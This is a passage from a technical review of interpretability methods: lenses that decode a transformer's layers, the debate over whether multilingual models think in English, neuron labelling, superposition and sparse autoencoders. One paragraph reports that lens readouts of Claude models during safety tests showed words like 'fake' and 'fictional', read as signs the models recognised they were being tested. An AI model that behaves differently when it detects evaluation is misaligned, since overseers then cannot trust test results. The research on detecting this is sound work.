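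The problem also appears in a more recent model. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) trained a transformer to be readable but still found its middle layers in a "rotated frame" that the unembedding could not decode. A correction fitted to each layer made the computation visible several layers earlier.

### What the tuned lens learns to do

That correction is the tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced as a repair for the logit lens. It gives each layer a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$:

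$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

They trained $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to make the lens's probabilities match the model's final probabilities. In the example above, $A_\ell$ would learn the 90-degree rotation and the lens would give "dog". On real models, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens throughout and removed most of the bias. Ablating the directions that most affected the lens's output also tended to affect the model's output, so the lens uses some of the same information as the model.

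But the training rewards only agreement with the final output. Suppose a model has to give the colour of a planet, and a middle layer has identified the planet as Mars. The training penalises a lens that gives "Mars" at this layer and favours one that can predict "red" from the same state, because "red" is the final answer.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that this happens in Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a prompt of this kind, the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the model onwards, while another lens, which they introduced in the paper, gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". They also found that in the earliest layers the tuned lens's matrix hardly changed the state, and that the lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the constant $b_\ell$, which is the same for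 every input. In those layers the tuned lens predicts better mainly because it has learned which tokens are likely in general.

The tuned lens is good for finding out how early the final answer can be predicted from a layer's state, but poor for finding steps that differ from the answer. Most people who ask what a model is thinking hope to see those steps.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues published their alternative, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in July 2026. It corrects for changed coordinates without any training to predict the answer. If we nudge the state $h_{\ell,s}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $s$ very slightly, the later layers carry the nudge forward, and the final vectors $h_{L,t}$ at that position and later ones shift a little. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that relates the nudge to the shift. The J-lens uses its average:

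$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{texts},\; s \le t}{\mathrm{mean}}\; \frac{\partial h_{L,t}}{\partial h_{\ell,s}}, \qquad \mathrm{JLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr).$$

The average covers all positions $s$, all positions $t$ from $s$ onwards, and a thousand texts of 128 tokens each, chosen to resemble pretraining data. If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, which changes nothing, the J-lens would be the same as the logit lens. In the cat and dog example, the later layers rotate every nudge by 90 degrees, so $J_\ell$ is that rotation and the J-lens gives "dog".

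Averaging the Jacobian over many texts matters because a single prompt can tie a direction to a later step in the computation. On the prompt about the planet's colour, a nudge towards Mars raises the score of "red". A Jacobian from that prompt alone would turn "Mars" into "red", so the lens would show the result of a later step too early, as the tuned lens does. In most other texts, the same nudge should make the model more likely to write "Mars". The average therefore keeps what the later layers generally do with a direction and mostly removes what they do with it on one particular prompt. This helps separate a change of coordinates from a step in the computation, which the logit lens couldn't do.

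A word in the readout means that, across many texts, a state like this one tends to make the model more likely to say that word, now or later. Gurnee and colleagues say the model is "poised to verbalize" such concepts.

Researchers tested the logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens on six sets of prompts in which the model had to work out a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens found the concept more reliably than the other two in all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was modest in two of them. The tuned lens came last. On multi-step questions, removing the J-lens's direction for the hidden concept from the model's state changed the output about twice as much as removing the other lenses' directions. Swapping one concept's direction for another's could also change the answer.

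In one favorable case, an arithmetic prompt, the lens's layer-by-layer readout was a good guide to what the model was computing and when. Claude Opus 4.5 had to complete "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", for which the correct steps are 21, 42 and 49. In the readout, 21 reached the top first, then 42, and 49 only in the final layers. Patching experiments, which don't depend on the lens, found that the same depths mattered for the calculation.

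#### Where it falls short

Gurnee and colleagues describe several limits of the lens. It can show only concepts that have a single-token name, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words that the reader has to combine. It also gives what they call a bag of concepts. A readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related, so it can't distinguish "a spider has eight legs" from any other thought involving the same words. At some positions, the top words make no sense.

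In roughly the first third of the model, the readouts are mostly noise. The researchers don't know whether those layers hold nothing the model could put into words, or hold such content in a form that an average derivative can't capture. They also estimate that the concepts the lens picks out never account for more than 10% of the variation in the model's states, so the readout misses most of what a layer holds.

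An independent replication on two small models, GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, compared how highly the J-lens and the logit lens ranked the token the model was about to produce. The logit lens ranked it higher at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Fitting the J-lens on 150 texts instead of 30 made little difference.

This result is less damaging than it looks, because Gurnee and colleagues had already reported that the J-lens is the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token in Claude. They consider this an advantage, since a lens that predicts the output tends to hide the steps before it. The replication also found the J-lens worse at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, which is a bigger problem for the J-lens because it averages over effects on later positions. But the replication didn't look for unspoken intermediate concepts, which the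 J-lens is meant to find, and GPT-2 is the model on which the logit lens first worked well. So the J-lens has a good record on large Claude models but is unproven on small models.

### The text behind the lens

Fitting a J-lens requires choosing which texts to average over. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) used 1,000 sequences from WikiText-2, a collection of English Wikipedia articles. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used a lens fitted on 616 sequences of generic text, and cautions that its readouts are not evidence that the model uses the information. Gurnee and colleagues tried restricting their texts and skipping certain positions. Neither change noticeably improved the lens, and even ten texts were enough for it to beat the other two lenses. But they were measuring how well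 the lens performed, and two lenses can perform equally well while giving different words.

In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this by fitting one J-lens on 100 English web texts and another on 100 Chinese ones, then applying both to the same states from the same 80 prompts. To find out how much the choice of texts matters within a language, they repeated the process on Ministral-3-8B with a separate set of 100 texts in each language. The table gives the share of prompts on which two lenses had different top tokens.

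| Lenses compared on Ministral-3-8B | Layer 22 | Layer 26 | Layer 28 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and Chinese, first pair | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| English and Chinese, second pair | 100% | 85% | 70% | 65% |
| English and English | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Chinese and Chinese | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |

The same-language comparisons make this a strong result, because two English lenses disagreed on at most 8% of prompts. If 100 texts were too few for a stable lens, the two English lenses would have disagreed about as often as an English and a Chinese one.

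On a second model, Qwen3.5-9B, the English and Chinese lenses disagreed on 51% to 80% of prompts, depending on the layer. Using 300 texts instead of 100 hardly changed this. English and German lenses disagreed on 29% to 80% of prompts with 100 texts, even after the researchers excluded words that look alike in both languages, so the effect isn't limited to languages with different scripts. The researchers made no same-language comparisons on Qwen, so the evidence there is weaker.

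The fitting method also matters. When fitted on the same English texts, the J-lens and a simpler relative of the tuned lens disagreed on 49% to 92% of prompts on Qwen.

He et al. call this dependence on the texts "corpus conditionality". It probably comes from the averaging step, which removes whatever varies from text to text and keeps whatever stays the same. Averaging over a thousand English texts therefore removes differences in topic but keeps the language. A direction that stands for London in any language will make the model more likely to write "London" in English texts and "伦敦" in Chinese ones. The language of the corpus then becomes part of the lens and looks like a property of the state.

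#### Different words, shared features

One prompt, in Chinese, translates as "The capital of China is Beijing. The capital of the UK is". Applied to the same state at layer 26 of Qwen, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave "伦敦" (London). It would be odd to call these two tokens different thoughts.

To measure how often this happens, He and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the unembedding, which has one row for each token. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few entries in a large dictionary. The entries are features that several tokens can share. For example, the feature for the software sense of "bug" also contributes to related words. The researchers could then calculate how much each feature contributed to a token's score. In the London example, the same feature contributed most to both "London" and "伦敦".

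At that layer of Qwen, the English and Chinese lenses had different top tokens on 51% of prompts but the same leading feature on 75%. Across all four layers, when the top tokens differed, the leading feature was the same in 44% of cases on Qwen and about 60% on Ministral. The full sets of contributions were also similar in the Qwen disagreements, averaging 0.54 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with less than 0.10 for unrelated concepts.

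In many of the disagreements, then, the two lenses' outputs are close to translations of each other, but in more than half of the Qwen disagreements the leading feature differed too. At layer 21 of Qwen, the earliest one tested, the two lenses shared a leading feature on only 26% of all prompts. Features also depend on how the autoencoder was trained, although a different dictionary on Ministral gave a similar overall overlap.

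A lens may pick up properties of its corpus other than language. Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the readouts of Claude models during safety tests, and took them as a sign that the models recognised a test. To see whether such readings change, He and colleagues propose fitting lenses on texts that differ in how often they discuss oversight. That seems well worth doing before anyone relies on such words in a safety audit.

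### Do models think in English?

The choice of lens matters most in a dispute about multilingual models. Some people believe that a model given a question in Estonian thinks in English and translates its answer at the end. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) set out to test this in *Do Llamas Work in English?* by applying the logit lens to Llama-2, whose training text was about 90% English.

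Researchers gave Llama-2 four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur". The correct next token was 花 ("flower"). In the first half of the layers, the logit lens gave almost no probability to either 花 or "flower". Then the probability of "flower" rose sharply, and 花 overtook it only near the final layer. The pattern held for all three sizes of Llama-2, from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. The researchers didn't use the tuned lens because it is trained to match the model's final output, here Chinese, which would "optimize away" any English in the earlier layers.

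"Do Llamas Work in English?" suggests that Llama-2's middle layers hold concepts that belong to no particular language, and that the vectors for these concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones. It doesn't conclude that the model translates into English and then works from there, as popular accounts say.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argued that models make their key decisions in a space closest to English. They had four models write sentences in several languages and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit lens at intermediate layers. For Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, which was trained mainly on English, and for 41% in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but in Aya and Llama-3.1-70B, small grammatical words mostly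 didn't.

Gurnee and colleagues reached a similar view with the J-lens. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of 小 ("small"). The model answered 大 ("big"), and in the middle layers the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. They wrote that the model "in some sense 'thinks in English'".

He and colleagues point out that the language of the words a lens shows can't establish which language the model computes in. On 39 of their 80 Qwen prompts, the readouts across layers were mostly in Latin script with the English lens and mostly in Chinese script with the Chinese lens. A researcher with only one of these lenses could conclude that Qwen thinks in that lens's language. The lenses disagreed this way less often with 300 texts each, so some of the disagreement may disappear with the thousand that Gurnee and colleagues used. But a larger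 sample doesn't fix the problem if its texts are still mostly in one language, and pretraining data is usually mostly English.

This criticism is strongest against the J-lens result. The logit lens isn't fitted on any texts, so the English words that Wendler and Schut found can't have come from a fitting corpus. But the logit lens has its own bias. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) compared three ways of assigning a language to the same states, using up to 12 models and 27 languages. The first two were the logit lens and the tuned lens. The third method doesn't use words. It learns where the states for each language usually lie, then finds which language's region a new state falls in.

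The logit lens produced the most English. The tuned lens and the method that doesn't decode states into words both favoured the language of the task, though the tuned lens may have done so because it skips ahead to the output. For the method without words, the gap was widest in models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama-3.1. A state can therefore lie in the region typical of French even when the unembedding turns it into an English word.

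The answer probably depends on the model as well as the method. Bayazit and colleagues found that English competed strongly with the correct language in Llama-2 but much less in Apertus-8B, the most multilingual of the three models they compared on translation. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) used the logit lens and found that Qwen-3 shifted to English at an earlier layer than Swallow, a model with extra training in Japanese. The paper describes such readings as suggestive rather than causal evidence.

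#### Evidence from interventions

Lenses alone can't settle the matter, so experiments that change a model's state are more informative. Gurnee and colleagues returned to the question about the opposite of 小 and swapped the J-lens directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer". The model's answer changed from 大 to 长, the Chinese word for "long". The directions that the lens had labelled with English words therefore helped produce the Chinese answer.

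This is good evidence that the model used a concept of bigness that isn't tied to Chinese output, but weaker evidence that the concept was English. The swap changed a direction in the residual stream, and "big" is only the lens's label for that direction. A lens fitted on Chinese texts might have labeled a very similar direction 大, and swapping it might have worked just as well. Running the same swap with both lenses would test this. If the English directions worked much better, that would support the claim that the model thinks in English, whereas equal results would be better described as a shared concept with two names. He and colleagues leave causal tests of shared features to future work.

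An experiment by Schut and colleagues comes closer to this comparison. They steered models towards a topic, such as animals, by adding a vector to the model's state while it wrote in a language other than English. Vectors made from English sentences generally worked better than vectors made from sentences in the output language. If the models stored topics in a completely language-neutral way, the two should have worked about equally well. But English vectors might work better just because the models were trained on far more English and so have more consistent states for English sentences, which wouldn't require the models to think in English.

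Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, found a special role for English without using a lens. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another. They then copied the state at the last token of the prompt from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time, and checked how the output changed. Their main model was Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers.

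In six of the comparisons, the good run was a translation into English and the bad run was a translation into another language. Copying the state at layer 15 or 16 was usually enough to switch the output to English. The copied state could come from the same sentence, a different sentence or an average over many sentences with no difference in the result, so the state at these layers carried an instruction about language and no information about the sentence.

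The content arrived one layer later. From layer 17, a state from the same sentence improved the translation, while a state from a different sentence made it worse. Multiple-choice reading questions showed the same jump. When the researchers copied the state from a run in which the model had answered correctly in another language, accuracy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. With a state from a different question, it stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. The choice of a particular non-English language came later still, at around layer 24. Two other models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, went through the three stages in the same order.

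English therefore seems to be the default in these models, and not because of a quirk in the unembedding or in the texts used to train a lens. The default applies to the language of the output, and it appears before the content and separately from it. The experiment changed only the last token's state, so it leaves open what form the content takes at earlier positions. The result fits well with the 2024 proposal by Wendler and colleagues that concepts are shared across languages but lean towards English. It gives little support to the idea that a model composes its answer in English and then translates it.

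## Does a neuron that responds to a concept stand for that concept?

A lens has to turn a layer's whole state into words, but a neuron is a single number, so a researcher can watch it rise and fall as the model processes a text. If the number rises whenever the text mentions France, people will call it the France neuron. If it is high when the model answers "Paris", they will probably give that neuron as the reason.

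Interpreting a neuron as a concept makes more sense than interpreting a coordinate of the residual stream that way, because the function $\sigma$ inside the MLP makes the neurons a privileged basis. The idea also had an impressive early success.

### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network, which processes text one piece at a time, on 82 million Amazon product reviews. It was trained only to predict the next byte (roughly the next character), without labels showing which reviews were favourable. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to judge sentiment from the network's 4,096 units, and noticed that one unit tracked sentiment directly. That unit alone classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units.

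To test whether the network used the unit, they also fixed its value while the network wrote reviews. At 1, the network produced reviews such as "Best hammock ever!" At −1, the reviews were mostly complaints, although some still contained a cheerful sentence.

So the unit encodes sentiment and its value affects the output, which is more than has been shown for most labeled neurons. The two accuracy figures don't support Radford and colleagues' further conclusion that this one number holds almost everything the network retains about sentiment. The other 4,095 units might hold copies of the same information, which wouldn't raise the combined score. Testing this would require removing the sentiment unit and measuring how well the remaining units predict sentiment.

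The sentiment neuron was also found in an unusual way. People who label neurons usually start with a neuron and look for a concept that matches it, but these researchers started with a concept and thousands of labelled reviews and looked for a matching neuron.

### Naming a neuron by its top examples

Researchers usually interpret a neuron by running a large collection of texts through the model, sorting them by how strongly they activate the neuron, and looking for something the top ten have in common. Those ten often share an obvious theme. But ten texts out of a few hundred thousand show only what activates the neuron most strongly, and only in that collection.

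Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, repeated the procedure on several collections. This is what they found for neuron 221:

| Collection | Sentences at the top | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | Questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears | The meaning of songs |
| Wikipedia passages | A football club's plans for a stadium, a pilot in the Battle of Britain, news from the manager of Queen, each opening with a date | Historical events, or sentences that begin with a date |
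| Novels | Characters taking a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket | Taking out an object |

Anyone who used only one of these collections would have been confident in the label. The researchers annotated 25 neurons this way and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four collections.

One test compared individual neurons with random directions, which mix all the neurons in arbitrary proportions. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained top examples (the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron or direction) or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, 82% of the sets from random directions, and 14% of the random draws. A shared theme among a neuron's top examples is therefore no evidence that the neuron is special, since an arbitrary direction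 will usually have one too.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. First, the four collections occupy different regions of BERT's state space, so the top sentences from each come from different places. Second, similar sentences lie close together within a region, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction tend to be alike. Third, people are good at finding patterns, though the six annotators ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 reported patterns per set.

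The "neurons" in this study were coordinates of BERT's final-layer state, not activations inside an MLP, so it isn't surprising that random directions did as well as they did. The result is stronger evidence against using a neuron's top examples to judge what it stands for than against the idea that MLP neurons stand for concepts.

Some patterns did carry over between collections. The researchers checked how often common words appeared as a coordinate's value rose. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of coordinate-word pairs showed a steady rise or fall. Only 1.9% did so in all four collections, but chance would have produced almost none. Some directions do have a stable relation to some words, but top examples are a poor way to find them.

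One reply is to choose better neurons and more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that promote one particular next token, using prompts from the Pile, a text collection drawn from many sources. The prompts that activated each neuron most strongly came from at least two of those sources. The paper argues that such neurons may escape the illusion, but accepts that it could return if a neuron activates most strongly in only one kind of text.

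### Five concepts in two dimensions

A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is polysemantic, and one that responds to a single concept is monosemantic. Superposition is the best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons. Suppose a model stores five concepts in two dimensions, as arrows spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. One concept is songs, and a neuron's input weights point along its arrow. The neuron's input for each concept is the cosine of the angle between that concept's arrow and the songs arrow, and ReLU replaces negative inputs with zero.

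| Concept in the text | Angle | Neuron's input | Neuron's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songs | 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dates | 72° | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Chemistry | 144° | −0.81 | 0 |
| Cooking | 216° | −0.81 | 0 |
| Law | 288° | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Because of superposition, a neuron might respond to songs, dates and law, but most strongly to songs. If every text in a collection contains one of these concepts at full strength, the neuron's top examples will all be about songs. A researcher will label it "songs" and be wrong about many of the texts that activate it. In a collection with no songs, the top examples would be about dates and law. Superposition may not explain neuron 221, but it would produce the same kind of disagreement between collections.

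Subtracting 0.31 from the neuron's input would avoid the problem, because the neuron would respond only to songs. But then the layer would need a separate neuron for each concept, and the idea behind superposition is that models have more concepts than neurons.

The arrangement works only if the concepts seldom appear together. When a text contains both songs and chemistry, their arrows add up to an arrow of length 0.62 that points in exactly the same direction as the arrow for dates. The model would then process a song about chemistry as if it were a date. If such texts are rare, the benefit of storing three more concepts may outweigh the occasional mistake.

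In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks that settled into arrangements of this kind, including pentagons, triangles and pairs of opposite arrows. Some neurons were monosemantic and others polysemantic. The researchers thought it "very unclear" how far the results extend to real models. The 2024 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* describes the general idea as compressing a large network, which has one concept per neuron, into a smaller one.

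A polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition, though. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that a model might have exactly as many concepts as dimensions but store them along axes rotated relative to its neurons. With two concepts and two neurons, a 45-degree rotation makes each concept involve both neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes another cause that Lecomte and colleagues found in 2024. Random starting weights can assign several concepts to the same neuron by accident, and training can then keep them there even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

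A neuron can also look polysemantic because the person interpreting it lacks the right concept. Someone who had never heard of prime numbers would see no pattern in a neuron that responded to 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11. The remedy depends on the cause. If a model has only rotated its concepts, a researcher can rotate them back, but no rotation can give every concept its own axis when the concepts are in superposition.

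### Asking a language model to write the labels

GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, too many for people to examine by hand. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe each one. They gave GPT-4 passages of text with the neuron's activations, and it proposed a description such as "days of the week". GPT-4 then used only that description to predict the neuron's activations on other passages. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. OpenAI, where the researchers worked, acknowledged that GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by people.

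About 1,700 neurons, or 0.6% of the total, scored at least 0.8. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the descriptions of a random 300 of these. They had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fitted each description, put these into sentences, and checked whether the neuron became active. It did for 64% of them (the description's precision). They also collected text that activated the neuron and checked whether it fitted the description. Only 50% did (the recall). The neuron labelled "days of the week" was active for "Wednesday" but not for "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

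These are poor results for the best 0.6% of the labels, although random pairings of neurons and descriptions scored zero. The test may be slightly harsh because it counted any activation above zero, while the scores from Bills and colleagues mostly reflected strong activations. But weak activations also matter because a later layer could use them. The neuron in the pentagon example, for instance, has an activation of 0.31 for dates.

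A label can score well despite poor precision because of how Bills and colleagues chose the test passages. Each score used ten passages, five with the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and the label is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but a random passage rarely contains "2001", so GPT-4 would almost always get a perfect score. Huang and colleagues avoided this by choosing test words that the label covered.

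Some descriptions of neurons are too vague to test. If a neuron is described as responding to "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", it isn't clear whether a question mark should activate it. More than 30% of the descriptions contained the vague phrase "related to", as in "pizza and related food items".

#### Do the labels pick out neurons that the model uses?

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the labelled neurons affected the model's behaviour. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. If certain neurons carry the year, copying their values from that prompt into "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. The researchers used similar tasks for numbers, verbs, places and expressions of time, which covered 27% of the descriptions. In each layer, they copied values for the neurons with the best-scoring descriptions for the concept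 and compared the effect with doing the same for an equal number of random neurons.

On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions did no better than random ones. They did better on numbers, but their effect was still far weaker than that of neurons the researchers chose by how closely their activations followed the relevant words. In the first layer, the best 20% of neurons by that measure accounted for 80% of the causal effect. The activations therefore helped to find neurons that the model used, though GPT-4's descriptions of those activations mostly didn't.

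Huang and colleagues found no task in which patching one neuron changed the model's answer, and the smallest groups that did change it contained hundreds of neurons. If that holds generally, no single neuron in GPT-2 XL is the reason for an answer, however accurately its label describes what it responds to. The sentiment unit seems to be an exception, although holding its value fixed for a whole review is a bigger intervention than patching it at one point.

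#### More than one label per neuron

One improvement is to give a neuron several labels, as *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) does. It reports that individual features respond to very diverse concepts. In *NeuronScope* (2026), Liu, Miao and colleagues used several language-model agents to draft a broad description, break it into separate conditions and group those that belonged together. They found about five groups per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. These counts may be too high, because they told the first agent to keep every plausible pattern.

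*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) points out that a neuron with five unrelated meanings can score as well as a neuron with one if its description is long enough to list all five. A high score therefore shows that a language model could describe the neuron's behaviour, but not that the neuron has only one meaning.

### Replacing neurons with learned features

Neurons may be the wrong unit for explaining a network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compares them with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most, in AlexNet, an early image classifier. The most important principal components gave more complete explanations than the most important neurons, meaning that they more accurately reflected what the network does, and people found them easier to interpret. A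 few components covered much of the variation, whereas neurons would have to be studied one by one. AlexNet is much older than current language models and works on images, so these results are only indirect evidence about language models.

The most popular alternative to neurons in language models is the sparse autoencoder, applied to a layer's states instead of the unembedding. Its features are directions, and there are many more of them than the layer has dimensions. A common version computes

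$$\hat{x} = D\,\mathrm{TopK}(Ex + e) + d,$$

where $x$ is a vector from the model. The encoder $E$ gives every feature a score, TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and the decoder $D$ adds up the corresponding directions to rebuild the vector as $\hat{x}$. The vectors $e$ and $d$ are learned constants. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. Older versions use ReLU instead of TopK and add an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the feature activations. In the pentagon example, a successful autoencoder would learn the five arrows as its dictionary. A text about dates would then activate one feature, "dates", rather than a neuron labelled "songs".

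People find learned dictionary directions easier to interpret than neurons. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) showed 481 participants nine images that strongly activated a neuron or a dictionary direction in an image classifier, and asked which of two new images belonged with them. Participants did better with dictionary directions in both classifiers tested, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. The dictionaries came from a related method, not from sparse autoencoders. The test also relied on strongly activating images, so it showed only that the directions looked coherent at their highest values, as Bolukbasi's random directions did. Researchers still name autoencoder features mostly by looking at what activates them, so they could easily repeat the mistakes people make with neurons.

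#### Features that change with the random seed

A sparse autoencoder starts from random weights. If it finds the concepts a model uses, the starting point shouldn't matter much. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained several autoencoders on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with its closest counterpart in another, and counted the pair as shared if the encoder directions and the decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

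Two training runs of an autoencoder with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Two runs of one with 32,000 features on the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%. Even after nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of features had appeared in only one run.

Some of the features that failed to match were still meaningful. One run on Pythia produced a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given that description, a language model could tell with 86.5% accuracy which texts activated the feature. The closest feature in the other run had a similarity to it of 0.10. Someone who had trained only the second autoencoder would have had no reason to suspect that this feature existed.

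The amount of disagreement depends on the method. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller ReLU autoencoders, found that more than 90% of features were shared. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that this older type is more stable. Larger dictionaries reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the model's states rather than as a list of what the model truly uses.

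Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a partial defence. They found that the features that recurred across seeds carried most of the information needed to rebuild the states and predict the next token. The unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or form. They also tended to lie in the same few-dimensional regions from run to run, even though their individual directions differed. If a model stores the month as a position on a circle, for example, one autoencoder might place its features at January, May and September, and another at March, July and November. Both sets would capture the same circle, so neither would be the single correct set.

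One approach is to train several autoencoders and trust the features that recur. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) supports this approach. It reports a correlation of 0.71 between a feature's stability (how consistently it recurs) and a measure of its monosemanticity, across 40 combinations of dataset, model and autoencoder. But stability doesn't show that the model uses a feature, because autoencoders with the same training objective may share the same bias. Autoencoders can even find readable features in networks with random weights.

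#### When a feature goes missing

Feature absorption is one such bias. An autoencoder may have one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Both should be active for "lion", but sometimes only the "lion" feature is. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that the training objective can reward this.

Suppose the model represents "lion" as the sum of two perpendicular arrows of length 1, one for the initial L and one for the animal. Using a separate feature for each arrow gives a total activation of 2. But "lion" always starts with L, so the autoencoder can learn a single "lion" feature that points along the sum. That feature rebuilds the state just as well with an activation of only 1.41, so its L1 penalty is smaller. The "starts with L" feature then doesn't activate for "lion" but still activates for other words that start with L. The paper shows that the penalty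 keeps falling as the specific feature absorbs more of the general one. The single feature has a similar advantage under TopK because it takes up one place instead of two.

An inactive feature is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. Someone who saw the "starts with L" feature at zero might conclude that the model had ignored the word's first letter, even though the information was in the state and in the "lion" feature. Top examples would not reveal the gap, because they only show texts where the feature is active. Paulo and Belrose found no absorption in their autoencoders, but noted that the available test was designed for the residual stream, while their autoencoders were trained on MLPs.

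A feature that responds to only one concept can still affect several. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) tested features against several known concepts at once. Most features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, and changing one feature often affected several concepts in the model's output.

### The case for going back to neurons

Autoencoders became popular partly because neurons had done badly in comparisons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that those comparisons measured the wrong thing. The comparisons used the output of the MLP's second matrix, $W_2$ or the down-projection, where the axes no longer have any special status, instead of the neurons' own activations.

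They compared the options by looking for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B. A circuit is a small set of components that accounts for the model's behaviour on a task. Here the task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". The researchers ranked components by their estimated contribution, kept the best ones as the circuit $C$, and replaced all the others with their average values. They scored the circuit by

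$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the model's preference for the correct verb over the incorrect one, $M$ is the whole model, and $\varnothing$ means that every component has its average value. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model. They also removed the circuit and left everything else in place, to check that the rest of the model couldn't do the task without it.

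Taking the numbers before the down-projection made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's contribution closed the remaining gap with autoencoders. About 200 neurons, out of more than 450,000 in the model, then gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Neurons have other advantages too. They are part of the model, so they don't change with the seed of a separate autoencoder, and they leave no reconstruction error. (Another approach is to train the model itself with mostly zero weights.)

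The researchers also traced how Llama answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 neurons with large contributions and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. Changing any group except "state" altered the model's top answer.

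One neuron in layer 23, automatically described as responding to the word "is" when referring to state capitals, had an effect by itself. For most of 50 such questions, changing its strength was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the name of the state. Huang and colleagues had looked for this kind of result in GPT-2 XL without success. The description covers when the neuron is active, but only the intervention showed that it helps the model move from a state to its capital.

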